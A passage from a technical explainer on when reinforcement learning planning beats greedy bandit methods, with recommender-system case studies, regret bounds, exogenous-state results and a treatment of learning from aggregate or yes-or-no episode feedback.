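In the last three rows, the control predicted only immediate engagement. Wang and colleagues' method is close to what SlateQ did, although they present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. A prediction of the discounted reward that follows an action is an estimate of Q under the current policy, and ranking items by that estimate improves the policy by one step.

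Spotify's podcast ranking has a similar origin. According to *Impatient Bandits*, researchers there started from a general reinforcement learning model and simplified it to score each show by the chance that a listener tries it, times the number of days they would then listen to it over the next 60. In repeated A/B tests, this approach increased engagement with the app. A later two-month test compared two ways of estimating the number of listening days, so it did not compare long-term and immediate objectives.

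A system described as reinforcement learning does not necessarily optimise over a longer horizon either. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, point out that some deployed systems, such as OneRec, in effect learn to agree with an existing ranking model. Their own music recommender does maximise reward over a listening session, and it beat models that predict the next track, though they compared the systems only by estimating performance from logged data.

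### Small gains and slow effects

Most of the gains at Pinterest are below half a percent, which is a modest improvement from predicting the rest of a session. The gains may be small because the controls were mature systems that are hard to improve, or because the tests ended too soon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. They reported that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If Pinterest's weekly users follow the same pattern, a gain of 0.11% after three or four weeks would grow to a little over 0.2%.

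Effects can also fade. Sigerson and colleagues recount that notification badges at Pinterest initially raised daily users by 7%, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. The published results come from the companies that built the systems, and those companies have little reason to publish a failed test.

Long-term metrics are also noisy, and the same experts doubted that waiting for them usually changes a decision. Netflix researchers looked back at 200 A/B tests and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. This result is compatible with planning because a two-week test measures much more than the immediate reward of a recommendation. A user may return many times in two weeks, so the test already captures many of the consequences of earlier recommendations. The finding is a good reason to judge a planning agent by a two-week test,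 but it doesn't justify training one on clicks.

The exceptions often involve the quality of content. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the control group's after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, who were more active by most measures after one month and less active after two years. A system trained on immediate engagement would have favoured the worse option in both cases. The planning systems described above probably would have too, because a horizon of four videos or ten hours ends long before such effects appear.

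Pinterest had a smaller version of this problem. Its first penalty for abandoned items treated any view shorter than one second as a bad sign, whoever the user was. Overall home feed metrics improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to half a second for those users, and the trend turned positive.

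### Whether a better proxy would be enough

The tests at Pinterest changed both how far ahead the system looked and which behaviour counted as good, so some of the gain may come from a better choice of short-term signals. SlateQ and *RecoMind* are better evidence that planning itself helps, because in each case the test and control systems optimised the same kind of reward over different horizons.

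Supporters of bandits can also argue that a bandit does not need to plan if it maximises a proxy that captures long-term value well enough. This is correct and follows from the Bellman equation, because an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q⋆ is already acting optimally. Both sides can therefore agree that Q⋆ is the ideal proxy, but they disagree about how to approximate it well.

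Choosing a proxy for a long-term outcome by hand is risky. In simulations with Spotify's data, *Impatient Bandits* tested an intuitive proxy for 60 days of listening: whether the listener returned to the show the next day. An algorithm that maximised this proxy had regret that kept growing at about the same rate, however much data it collected. At Pinterest, clicks and light browsing across many topics seemed to predict that users would return more often, but the relationship became negative when Wang and colleagues adjusted for how much each user had been shown.

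Even a good proxy can stop working once a system starts to maximise it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform where engagement at 7 days has predicted engagement at 60 days. If a team sends a notification every seven days, it can raise the first number without raising the second. Proxies taken from old logs also assume that later recommendations will stay the same, but the value of keeping a user in a session depends on what the system shows next. Q-learning handles this second problem better because each update uses the latest estimate of the best next action, so the values change along with the policy.

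Q-learning does not solve the first problem, because a planning agent also maximises whatever reward its designers chose. If that reward is watch time, the agent will look for any sequence of videos that increases it, including one that works by changing what the viewer likes.

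## When the best immediate choice is also the best long-run choice

Supporters of bandit methods and supporters of planning mostly disagree about how much an agent's actions change the situations it meets later. The Bellman equation shows when this influence matters and gives an upper bound on how much reward an agent can lose by ignoring it.

### When the future makes no difference to the choice

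If actions do not influence the next state, the future term in the Bellman equation is the same for all of them, so the greedy policy is optimal for any horizon. Greedy choice can also be optimal when actions do influence later states. Those states may all be equally valuable, or the greedy action's advantage in immediate reward may be too large for later rewards to offset. Calculating how large that advantage must be requires a measure of influence, usually total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two actions give to the same event. If a message raises the chance that a user is tired tomorrow from 20% to 21% and changes nothing else, the distance between sending it and not sending it is 0.01.

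Moving 1% of the probability from one next state to another changes the average future value by at most 1% of the difference between those two states' values. So the future terms of two actions differ by at most the distance between their next-state distributions times the spread, which is the gap in value between the most and least valuable next states. The greedy action is also the best long-run choice whenever its lead in immediate reward is at least that large.

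In the factory example, a sound machine is never worth more than 0.44 above a worn one. Running a sound machine instead of repairing it raises the chance of wear by 20 percentage points, so it lowers future value by at most 0.2 × 0.44 ≈ 0.09. It also earns 0.5 more immediately, so running is right however long the episode lasts. The same argument does not justify running a worn machine, which earns only 0.2 more than repairing it. That choice fully determines tomorrow's state, so the bound on lost future value is the full 0.44.

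### How much a greedy agent can lose

Suppose the next-state distributions of any two actions in the same state are at most δ apart, and the spread of future values is at most D. Over H decisions, a greedy agent then loses at most H × δ × D compared with the best policy. The argument has three steps:

1. Take a single decision. The greedy action earns at least as much immediate reward as any other, so it can only lose through the future term, and that loss is at most δ × D.
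2. Imagine a series of agents. The first follows the best policy throughout, the second is greedy for one step and then follows the best policy, the third is greedy for two steps, and so on up to an agent that is always greedy. Each agent differs from the previous one in a single decision, so it does worse by at most δ × D.
3. There are H such changes between the first agent and the last, so the total loss is at most H × δ × D.

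With H = 10, δ = 0.01 and D = 1, the loss is at most 0.1. The limit can be tightened to 0.09 because nothing follows the last decision. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, a loss of 0.1 is 10% of the maximum. With 1,000 decisions, the same formula gives a limit of 10, which is uninformative because no agent can lose more than 1.

Even when δ is small, ignoring the influence of actions can therefore lose a lot of reward if tasks are long and effects last. Suppose an app earns 1 on a day when it sends a message and 0.9 on a day when it does not, but each message has a 1% chance of making the user delete the app for good. Over 100 days, an app that sends a message every day earns 63 on average. The best plan sends messages only on the last eleven days and earns 91 on average, so ignoring the 1% risk loses 30% of the achievable reward.

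To use the limit H × δ × D, a designer must know how much long-run values vary, which a bandit algorithm does not estimate. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) develops limits based on other features of the problem. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) states one that, for a greedy agent, depends on the rewards only through the best immediate reward in each state.

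That limit follows from comparing a greedy agent and an optimal agent that start in the same state. After k steps, their chances of being in any given set of states differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. In the same state, the greedy agent earns at least as much as the other. It can only fall behind by ending up in worse states, and then by at most κ per step, where κ is the largest difference between the best immediate rewards of two states. Adding this up over an endless process with discount factor γ gives

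loss ≤ κ · γδ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ))].

For γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and κ = 1, the loss is at most 0.83, out of a maximum possible return of 10. For the messaging app over 100 days, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 37 on the loss, and the actual loss is 27.

Lefebvre and Durand tighten the limit by counting only the states in which the greedy and optimal policies choose different actions. An action with a large influence does no harm if both policies would take it.

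### A user who tires of messages

Greedy choice and planning can differ greatly when the influence is strong, as in a different messaging app whose user is either rested or tired. The app can send a message or wait.

| User | Action | Reward | User next time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rested | Send | 1 | Tired |
| Rested | Wait | 0.6 | Rested |
| Tired | Send | 0.2 | Tired |
| Tired | Wait | 0.1 | Rested |

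The app makes ten decisions, starting with a rested user. A greedy app always sends, because sending earns more than waiting whether the user is rested (1 versus 0.6) or tired (0.2 versus 0.1). It earns 1 once and 0.2 nine times, for a total of 2.8. The best plan waits nine times and sends on the last decision, when tiring the user no longer matters. It earns 9 × 0.6 + 1 = 6.4.

Nearly all of the 3.6 lost comes from repeatedly choosing 0.2 over 0.1 when the user is tired. The first message accounts for very little of it, because an app that sent that message and then planned perfectly would still earn 6.3.

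As with the factory machine, more data does not close this gap. A bandit algorithm still loses 3.6 per episode after a million episodes. A planning agent needs to try each of the four combinations only once, because each always has the same result.

The best policy also depends on how much the app's designers care about later rewards. If the process never ends and the discount factor is γ, there are three cases:

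- **γ up to 0.125.** The greedy policy is optimal. Waiting with a tired user costs 0.1 now and gains 0.8γ, since under the greedy policy a rested user is worth 0.8 more than a tired one.
- **γ from 0.125 to 0.8.** The best policy alternates, sending when the user is rested and waiting when the user is tired.
- **γ above 0.8.** The best policy always waits. Waiting earns 1.2 every two steps and alternating earns 1.1, but alternating pays out sooner, which matters less as γ rises.

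Raising γ beyond 0.8 changes nothing further. Lefebvre and Durand call such a point the Blackwell discount factor.

The greedy policy can be optimal when actions have a weaker influence on the user's next condition. Suppose that 90% of the time the next condition is a coin flip, whatever the app does, and that the table applies only the other 10% of the time. Waiting with a tired user still loses 0.1 immediately, but now gains only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 later, so the greedy policy is optimal. It stays optimal until the table applies more than 12.5% of the time. The threshold for γ is the same, because both numbers multiply the future term. So a bandit can be the right choice even when the designer is sure that actions influence the user.

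### How much planning is enough

Problems that do need planning often need less of it than their length suggests. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) studies a simple planner that estimates the long-run value of each action, assuming all later actions are random, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

This is enough to solve the message example. If the app acts at random from tomorrow on, a rested user is worth 0.65 more than a tired one. That is more than the 0.4 the app gives up by waiting when the user is rested, so it waits at every decision before the last, which is the best plan.

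*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) tested this kind of planning on standard benchmark problems with "sticky" actions, meaning that the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. This planning approximately solved more than half of the problems, and many more needed only a few extra steps of dynamic programming first.

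These agents are greedy about estimated long-run value rather than immediate reward. They do badly when only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, since random behaviour almost never finds it. Delay alone doesn't make a problem hard by this measure, so a problem is still easy if every correct action earns a reward but the agent receives all the rewards at the end.

### When only part of the state responds to actions

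In many problems, actions affect only part of the state. A shop's orders change its stock but not its customers' demand. Researchers call the part that actions can change "endogenous" and the part that evolves on its own "exogenous".

Suppose the messaging app also sees the weather, which is sunny or rainy with equal probability each day. A message to a rested user now earns 1.5 on a sunny day and 0.5 on a rainy one, and the other rewards are unchanged. The average reward for such a message is still 1, so the best plan that ignores the weather still earns 6.4. The best plan overall messages a rested user when it is sunny and otherwise waits, except that on the last day it also messages a tired user. It earns 7.6 on average. A greedy app that sees the weather earns 3.7.

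The weather matters for today's decision, but the app can average over tomorrow's weather because its actions don't affect it. Even with a thousand kinds of weather, it would need only two averaged long-run values for each day, one for a rested user and one for a tired user. The difference between them is 0.53 to 0.85, depending on how many days are left. Sending a message on a sunny day earns 0.9 more than waiting, which is more than this difference, so sending is also the better long-run choice.

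Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs*, use this idea to work out how much data such problems need. One of their examples is the game Tetris, where the board is the controlled state and the next piece is the context. For each board x, the agent learns the average value V̄(x) over all possible pieces. When a piece z arrives, it picks the action with the highest

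r(x, a, z) + γ · Σ P(x′ | x, a, z) · V̄(x′), summing over next boards x′.

An agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities needs about 1/[(1 − γ)³ε²] sample contexts to come within ε of the best policy. Pla and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better, apart from constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (10% of the maximum value), that is about 1,000 samples. The formula includes neither the number of boards nor the number of contexts. A general-purpose learner that treats each pair of board and piece as a separate state would need about that many samples for each action in each state.

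The saving shrinks if the agent also has to learn the transitions. In a new context, it doesn't know where its actions lead, so it needs fresh samples before deciding. Pla and colleagues show that it needs about 1/[(1 − γ)³ε²] samples per new decision, even with two states and two actions, unless the amount of data gathered beforehand grows with the number of contexts. In practice, gathering that much data requires a simulator that the agent can consult before it acts. Their results also assume that contexts are independent, which would exclude weather that persists from day to day.

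### Learning without exploring

When the exogenous part follows a pattern, the agent can learn that pattern by watching, whatever actions it takes. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) uses this in a simulation where a trader must sell up to 100 shares by the end of the day. The price takes one of 1,000 values, and the trader's sales don't affect it. The agent knows in advance the simple arithmetic that determines the trader's holdings.

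Ordinary Q-learning updates one estimate after each step. Maran and colleagues' version uses each observed price movement to update the estimates for every combination of 101 possible holdings and 101 possible actions, 10,201 in all. This works because the price would have moved the same way whatever the trader held or sold. The upper bound on regret falls by a factor of about 100, the square root of 10,201.

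In the simulation, the new method came close to its final performance within 10 to 100 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning improved slowly throughout. PPO, a widely used neural-network algorithm, reached a similar level but was unstable along the way. The new method had correct knowledge of how holdings change, and the simulation assumed that the trader is too small to move the market, so the results show the benefit under ideal conditions.

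Such agents still plan, but they may not need to explore. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that an agent can estimate the exogenous process from what it has seen, follow the best plan for that estimate, and repeat. Its regret grows like √K over K episodes, and this bound does not depend on the number of endogenous states or actions. The agent must know both the rewards and how its actions affect the endogenous state. If either is unknown, regret can grow in proportion to K for any agent that never explores, because it may never try the action that would correct its mistake.

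When the shop in the example sells out, it does not see how many more customers would have bought something. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this missing information increases regret. Let r measure the complexity of the exogenous part, where r is at most the number of values that part can take. The best achievable regret grows like H√(rK) if the agent observes the exogenous state and like Hr√K if it does not. With r = 100, hidden demand therefore makes regret about ten times larger.

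Even so, this can be far better than treating the shop as a general MDP. The state must include every order still on its way, so the number of states grows exponentially with the delivery time, whereas r depends only on demand. But Wan and colleagues proved that any MDP with finitely many states, actions and reward values can be rewritten in this form, so dividing a state into two parts saves data only when the exogenous part is simple.

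*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that if the reward is a sum of two terms, and one depends only on exogenous variables, the agent can subtract that term without changing the best policy. For example, if sunshine added 0.3 to a day's reward whatever the app did, subtracting it would only remove noise. But dropping an exogenous variable altogether can lower the reward. In the example above, the weather changes how much a message is worth, and an app that ignored it would earn 6.4 instead of 7.6.

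### A test for whether actions matter

Designers often don't know whether their actions influence later states. Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*, developed an algorithm that learns this while it runs. It compares two hypotheses:

- **Bandit.** In each state, the next state has the same probabilities whichever action the agent takes.
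- **MDP.** In at least one state, the probabilities depend on the action.

The designer first chooses p, the probability that the problem is a bandit, based on what they know about it. The algorithm then calculates the Bayes factor K, which is the probability of the observed transitions under the MDP hypothesis divided by their probability under the bandit hypothesis. The updated probability of a bandit is

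1 / [1 + K · (1 − p)/p].

To calculate K, the algorithm needs an assumption about which transition probabilities are plausible before it sees any data. Zhang and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for unknown probabilities. In its simplest form, it treats every set of probabilities as equally likely. With two possible next states, the probability of a particular sequence in which one state comes up m times and the other n times is then m! · n! / (m + n + 1)!. Under the bandit hypothesis, the algorithm applies this formula once per state, to the pooled outcomes of all actions. Under the MDP hypothesis, it applies the formula to each action separately and multiplies the results.

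Suppose four of five messages to a rested user are followed by a tired user, as is one of five decisions to wait. Under the MDP hypothesis, the probability of these results is (4! · 1!/6!)² = 1/900. Under the bandit hypothesis, it is 5! · 5!/11! = 1/2,772. K is therefore 2,772/900, or about 3.1. The table shows how K changes with more data for a strong influence and a weak one.

| Tries of each action | Tired after a message | Tired after waiting | K | Chance of a bandit if p = 50% | Chance of a bandit if p = 90% |
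| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.1 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 6% | 36% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 546 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 0.47 | 68% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 550 | 450 | about 1,200 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

A strong influence shows up within a few dozen tries. With a weak influence, the first 200 observations favour the bandit hypothesis, because the MDP hypothesis has more unknown probabilities to fit and a difference of ten percentage points is not yet enough to justify them.

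The designer also supplies a bandit algorithm and a planning algorithm. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. Calculate the current probability that the problem is a bandit.
2. Use the bandit algorithm for the whole episode with that probability, and the planning algorithm otherwise.
3. Act for H steps and record the states, actions and rewards.
4. Give the new data to both algorithms, including the one that was not in use.

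If p is 1, this is the bandit algorithm, and if p is 0, it is the planning algorithm. Designers can also make the test faster by leaving out any variable they know to be exogenous, such as the weather.

### The River Swim experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on River Swim, a standard problem that is hard for short-sighted agents. The agent is in one of six positions along a river. Swimming left always works, and the left end gives a small reward. Swimming right is against the current and succeeds only some of the time, but the right end gives a large reward. A greedy agent has no reason to swim through the middle, where there is no reward.

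In a 2020 workshop version of the work, Zhang and colleagues ran three simulations:

- the original River Swim;
- a bandit version, with the same rewards but with each of the six positions equally likely at the next step, whatever the agent does;
- a mixture, in which each step follows the original rules half of the time and the bandit rules the other half.

The experiments started with p = 0.9, which strongly favoured the bandit hypothesis. In runs with 25 steps per episode, the probability of the bandit hypothesis rose towards 1 in the bandit version and fell towards 0 in the other two. The combined method had lower regret than the planning algorithm in the bandit version and about the same regret in the original. It also beat two optimistic algorithms that adapt to bandit structure without testing for it.

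The 2022 version added a simulated phone app that encourages people to walk. A message usually raises the user's step count immediately, but a badly timed one makes the user more likely to lose interest. Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength of the influence gradually and started from p = 0.5. At every strength, the combined method beat the less suitable of the bandit and planning algorithms. In most cases it also matched or beat the better one, partly because using the bandit algorithm early on works like a deliberately shortened horizon.

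The exception was the walking app simulation with a moderate influence, where the planning algorithm did better. Actions change the next state much less there than in River Swim, so the test took a long time to rule out a bandit, and the method kept using the bandit algorithm in the meantime.

The evidence comes only from simulations with at most 24 states. The method assumes that the environment does not change over time, which is doubtful for human users, and handling continuous states would require a model of how they evolve. The method's proven guarantee is the same as the planning algorithm's, so its faster learning in bandit problems has so far been shown only in experiments.

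The test checks whether actions influence the next state at all, but a designer needs to know whether greedy choice is optimal. Greedy choice can be optimal even when actions do influence the next state, as it is when the message table applies only 10% of the time. With enough data, the test would reject the bandit hypothesis in that case, and the method would switch to a planning algorithm that needs more learning to reach the same policy.

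The opposite mistake, treating an MDP as a bandit, is worse. The test can detect an influence only on variables the system records. If the messaging app recorded the weather but not whether the user was tired, the test would indicate more and more strongly that the problem is a bandit, while the greedy policy kept earning less than half the reward of the best plan.

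## What an agent gains from seeing intermediate states and rewards

A messaging app that does not record whether its user is tired cannot adjust to the user's tiredness, and it also learns more slowly what effect its messages have. To see how much slower, we can compare agents that face the same task and differ only in what they observe while learning.

### The rewards of actions not taken

The simplest kind of extra feedback is the reward that each untaken action would have earned. In a bandit with A actions, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that sees only the reward of the action it takes (bandit feedback) has a regret of about √(AT), up to constant factors. If it sees the rewards of all actions (full information), its regret is about √(T log A).

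After n rounds, the agent with full information has n observations of every action, so each of its estimates is off by about 1/√n. A few of the A estimates will be off by more by chance, but the largest error grows only like √(log A). The agent with bandit feedback has to divide its n rounds among the actions, which leaves about n/A observations of each and errors of about √(A/n). The table shows the resulting regret over 100,000 rounds.

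| Actions | Regret if the agent sees every reward | Regret if it sees only its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 263 | 447 |
| 10 | 480 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 831 | 10,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,177 | 100,000 (the maximum) |

With two actions, the extra feedback hardly matters. With a thousand actions, it cuts the regret by a factor of 12, so the agent reaches the same average regret in about 1/145 as many rounds. With a million actions, an agent with bandit feedback can try at most a tenth of them in 100,000 rounds.

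Seeing the rewards of all actions helps much less in an MDP, where the agent must still explore to learn the transitions. In *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026), Li and Tsuchiya study MDPs whose rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. They note that when the transitions are unknown, standard methods have the same regret guarantee whether the agent sees the rewards of all actions or only of those it took.

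### The combination lock

Seeing intermediate states can matter far more. Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. The reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise.

An agent that sees only whether the lock opened faces a bandit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) arms, one for each sequence. Each failed try rules out only one sequence, so the agent needs about half a million tries on average.

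Now suppose the agent also sees, after each press, whether it is still on the right path. If it goes wrong at the seventh press, it knows that the other button is correct for that press. Each failed try settles one more press, so the agent fails at most 20 times, and about 10 times on average. With ten buttons instead of two, it would fail at most 180 times, even though there would be 10²⁰ possible sequences.

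This agent knows what the signal means. An agent that sees two unlabelled states at each step and doesn't know which one leads to the reward can still find out by trying every combination of step, state and button. There are 78 combinations, and each episode can cover at least one new one, so 78 episodes are enough.

*Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) uses the same construction to prove a general limit. In its version, the right sequence is rewarded slightly more than half of the time and every other sequence exactly half of the time. If an agent sees only the total reward of each episode, its worst-case regret is at least about √(Aᴴ·T) or T, whichever is smaller. With two actions and 20 steps, √(Aᴴ·T) is 1,024√T, and the agent learns essentially nothing in its first million episodes. An agent that sees the states and rewards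 has a regret of about 9√T in an MDP this size, so it needs about 1/13,000 as many episodes to reach the same average regret.

Many tasks are easier than a lock. Zhuo and colleagues also simulated an agent that receives 15 or 20 random offers one at a time and can keep only two, three or four of them. The policy could respond to how many choices were left, but their learning algorithm received only the total value of the offers it kept. Over two million episodes, a standard algorithm that received every state and reward had the lowest regret, but their algorithm's regret was comparable. With 15 offers and two choices, theirs ran in 134 seconds, compared with 947 for the standard algorithm. In such tasks, the regret guarantee grows exponentially with the number of choices, not the number of steps.

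### Why random exploration still fails

Seeing the states does not help an agent that explores at random. A random agent opens the lock once in about a million tries, whether or not it can see that it has left the path. Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration has the same problem. Until the lock first opens, every reward is 0, so every estimate stays at 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another.

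*Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (Kash, Reyzin and Yu, 2024) gives an example in which learning from rewards makes matters worse. An agent moves along a row of states and can see which one it is in. In every state between the two ends, two of the three actions move it one step left and give a reward of 1, and the third moves it one step right and gives no reward. The far right end gives a very large reward. With 20 states, an agent that picks actions at random takes about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the right end, and each additional state doubles the wait. An agent that always goes right takes 19 steps. A learner that follows the rewards it has received will go right even less often than the random agent.

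The remedy is to explore on purpose, with an uncertainty bonus like LinUCB's. In an MDP, the agent also has to carry the bonus backward through the Bellman equation, so that it is worth travelling to a state where something remains untried. In the lock, this works as follows:

1. The agent gives every combination of state and button that it has not tried a value of 1, the highest possible.
2. It presses buttons until it leaves the path, say at the seventh press.
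3. It now knows that six particular presses lead to a state with an untried button. Dynamic programming passes the value of 1 back through those six states.
4. It repeats the six presses and tries the other button at the seventh.

If the agent hasn't been told which states are off the path, it will also use some tries to explore them. Kash and colleagues point out that the same approach solves the row of states, although the size of the bonus needs some tuning.

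The policy gradient method, which YouTube used to train one of its recommenders, does not include such a bonus. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) warn in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* that the number of samples the method needs can grow exponentially with the horizon when exploration is difficult.

Designers often avoid the problem by changing the reward. If the lock gave a reward of 1/20 for every correct press, even a bandit algorithm that maximises immediate reward would open it after at most 20 wrong presses. But the designer must already know which presses are correct.

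### A bandit learner in every state

Kash and colleagues proved that an agent that sees its state can solve an MDP by running a separate bandit algorithm in each state. Each algorithm chooses the actions in its own state, and its payoff for an action is the discounted sum of the rewards that the whole system collects afterwards. The algorithms never share estimates.

Each learner's payoffs keep changing because the learners in other states are changing their behaviour too. Kash and colleagues therefore use bandit algorithms that can handle arbitrarily changing payoffs, and they require each algorithm to change its behaviour slowly. They also assume that, under every policy, the agent spends at least some fraction β of its time in every state in the long run, and that its starting state quickly stops affecting where it is likely to be. The regret then grows like √T, the best possible rate.

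The price is in the other factors. With EXP3, a standard algorithm for changing payoffs, the bound is about

τ² · (S² + SA/(1 − γ)) / [(1 − γ)³β³] · √T,

where τ measures how slowly the system forgets its starting point and is at least 1. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the factor in front of √T is about 300 million, even if β and τ have their most favourable values of 0.1 and 1. Since regret cannot exceed 10 per step here, the guarantee is uninformative until about 10¹⁵ steps. Real performance may be much better than this bound, and Kash and colleagues expect that others could improve it.

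The conditions are a more serious limit, and neither the factory machine nor the messaging app meets the first one. An operator who never repairs the machine ends up with a permanently worn machine, and an app that always waits never has a tired user, so β is 0 in both cases. Without this condition, a learner may almost never act, as happens near the right end of the row of states. The method is therefore safest where the agent will visit every state regularly whatever it does, and there the learners don't need to explore together.

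Local learning alone does not cause the problem. Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm also adjusts the action probabilities separately in each state, but it calculates its values by working backward through estimated transitions, favouring unexplored states. It needs no minimum β, and its regret over T episodes is at most about HS√(AT), which matches the standard methods that optimise over all states at once.

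### Learning from a single total

The agent that opened the lock after at most 20 failures saw every state but only one reward, at the end. This is called trajectory feedback or aggregate feedback, where the agent sees all the states and actions of an episode but only the sum of the rewards. It is common in practice because scoring a whole car journey is much easier than scoring every turn of the wheel, and a long task for a language model may be judged only once, at the end.

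The agent can often work out the individual rewards by comparing episodes. Suppose an operator of the factory machine receives only a two-day total:

| Episode | Day one | Day two | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Run a sound machine | Run a sound machine | 1.0 |
| 2 | Run a sound machine | Run a worn machine | 0.7 |
| 3 | Repair a worn machine | Run a sound machine | 0.5 |

The first episode shows that running a sound machine earns 0.5 a day. The operator then assigns credit by subtracting this from the other totals, finding that running a worn machine earns 0.2 and repairing one earns 0.

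Real rewards vary by chance, so the equations will not agree exactly. Efroni and colleagues use least squares to find the rewards that fit all the totals best. For each episode, let n be the list of how often the agent visited each combination of state and action, and let y be the total reward. The estimated rewards are

(λI + Σ n·nᵀ)⁻¹ · Σ y·n, summing over past episodes,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. This is the same calculation that LinUCB uses, with visit counts in place of facts about the reader. If two combinations always occur equally often whatever the agent does, least squares cannot separate their rewards, but then the value of every policy depends only on their sum.

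Each episode of the practical version of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate the rewards by least squares.
2. Add random noise to the estimates, with more noise where the totals say little. This is Thompson sampling, which goes back to Thompson's 1933 paper, and it makes the agent try policies that might turn out to be good.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the visible states, with a bonus for combinations that the agent has rarely tried.
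4. Find the best policy for these numbers by dynamic programming, run it, and record the visit counts and the total.

### What per-step rewards are worth

Efroni and colleagues proved a regret bound of about S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K over K episodes. With 10 states, two actions and 20 steps, that is about 25,000√K. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lowered the bound to about √(SAH³K) for large K, or 400√K in the same example. Agents that see every reward have the same rate, once the rewards are on the same scale. In the long run, then, an agent that sees only the totals would gain almost nothing from seeing the individual rewards, because it can recover them from the totals while it learns the transitions.

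Research on segment feedback, where the agent receives one number for each part of an episode, reaches a similar conclusion. Du et al. (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, found that cutting an episode into more segments barely reduced regret when the feedback was the sum of the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this to large state spaces where the rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. When the agent knows the transitions, the best achievable regret is about d√(HK) whether it sees one total or 20 separate rewards. This makes sense because the agent is choosing between policies, and a total is a direct but noisy measurement of a policy's quality.

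All of these results assume that the rewards have fixed averages. If the rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes, the agent cannot combine the totals from different episodes, because each total comes from a different set of rewards. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, showed that in this setting, when the agent knows the transitions, the best achievable regret is about H√(SAK) with per-step rewards and H²√(SAK) with totals. For a 20-step task, regret is 20 times higher with totals, and reaching the same average regret takes 400 times as many episodes.

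Lancewicki and Mansour's algorithm credits every action in an episode with the whole total, including rewards that arrived before the action. This does not bias the choice between actions, because today's action cannot change yesterday's reward. Suppose the machine was sound on day one, the operator ran it and earned 0.5, and it is worn on day two. Running it now earns 0.2 and repairing it earns 0. The whole-episode totals are 0.7 and 0.5, so the difference is still 0.2. Lancewicki and Mansour call the expected total, given that the agent visits a state and takes an action there, the U-function. Ranking actions by U gives the same order as ranking them by Q. But the earlier rewards add noise, and the agent needs more data to average it out.

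### Yes-or-no feedback

Reward totals work well as feedback because they are numbers. People who judge an episode often say only whether it was good, which loses much more information. Du et al. and Liu and colleagues model the chance of a "yes" as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the total reward. This S-shaped curve is nearly flat at its ends. If x is 19 or 20, the judge will say "yes" in all but a few cases in a billion, so the agent cannot tell the two totals apart. If x is 0 or 1, the chances are 50% and 73%, and a few dozen answers are enough to see the difference.

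Liu and colleagues proved that, if the agent knows the transitions, regret grows at least in proportion to e^(H/2m) · √m, where m is the number of equal segments that receive a verdict and each reward is between −1 and 1. For a 20-step task, this factor is:

| Verdicts per episode | Steps per verdict | Factor in the regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 10 | 210 |
| 4 | 5 | 24 |
| 10 | 2 | 8.6 |
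| 20 | 1 | 7.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts. Increasing the number of verdicts per episode from one to four reduces the factor about 900 times, while increasing it from four to 20 reduces it only about three times more. Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode, but they found no substantial advantage over equal segments in their analysis.

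An agent can still learn when it gets feedback only on whole episodes, but it learns more slowly. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) describes an algorithm that receives one label per episode and whose regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes. In *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, Mao, Fan and colleagues proved a guarantee of the same form for agents that are told only which of two episodes a judge preferred.

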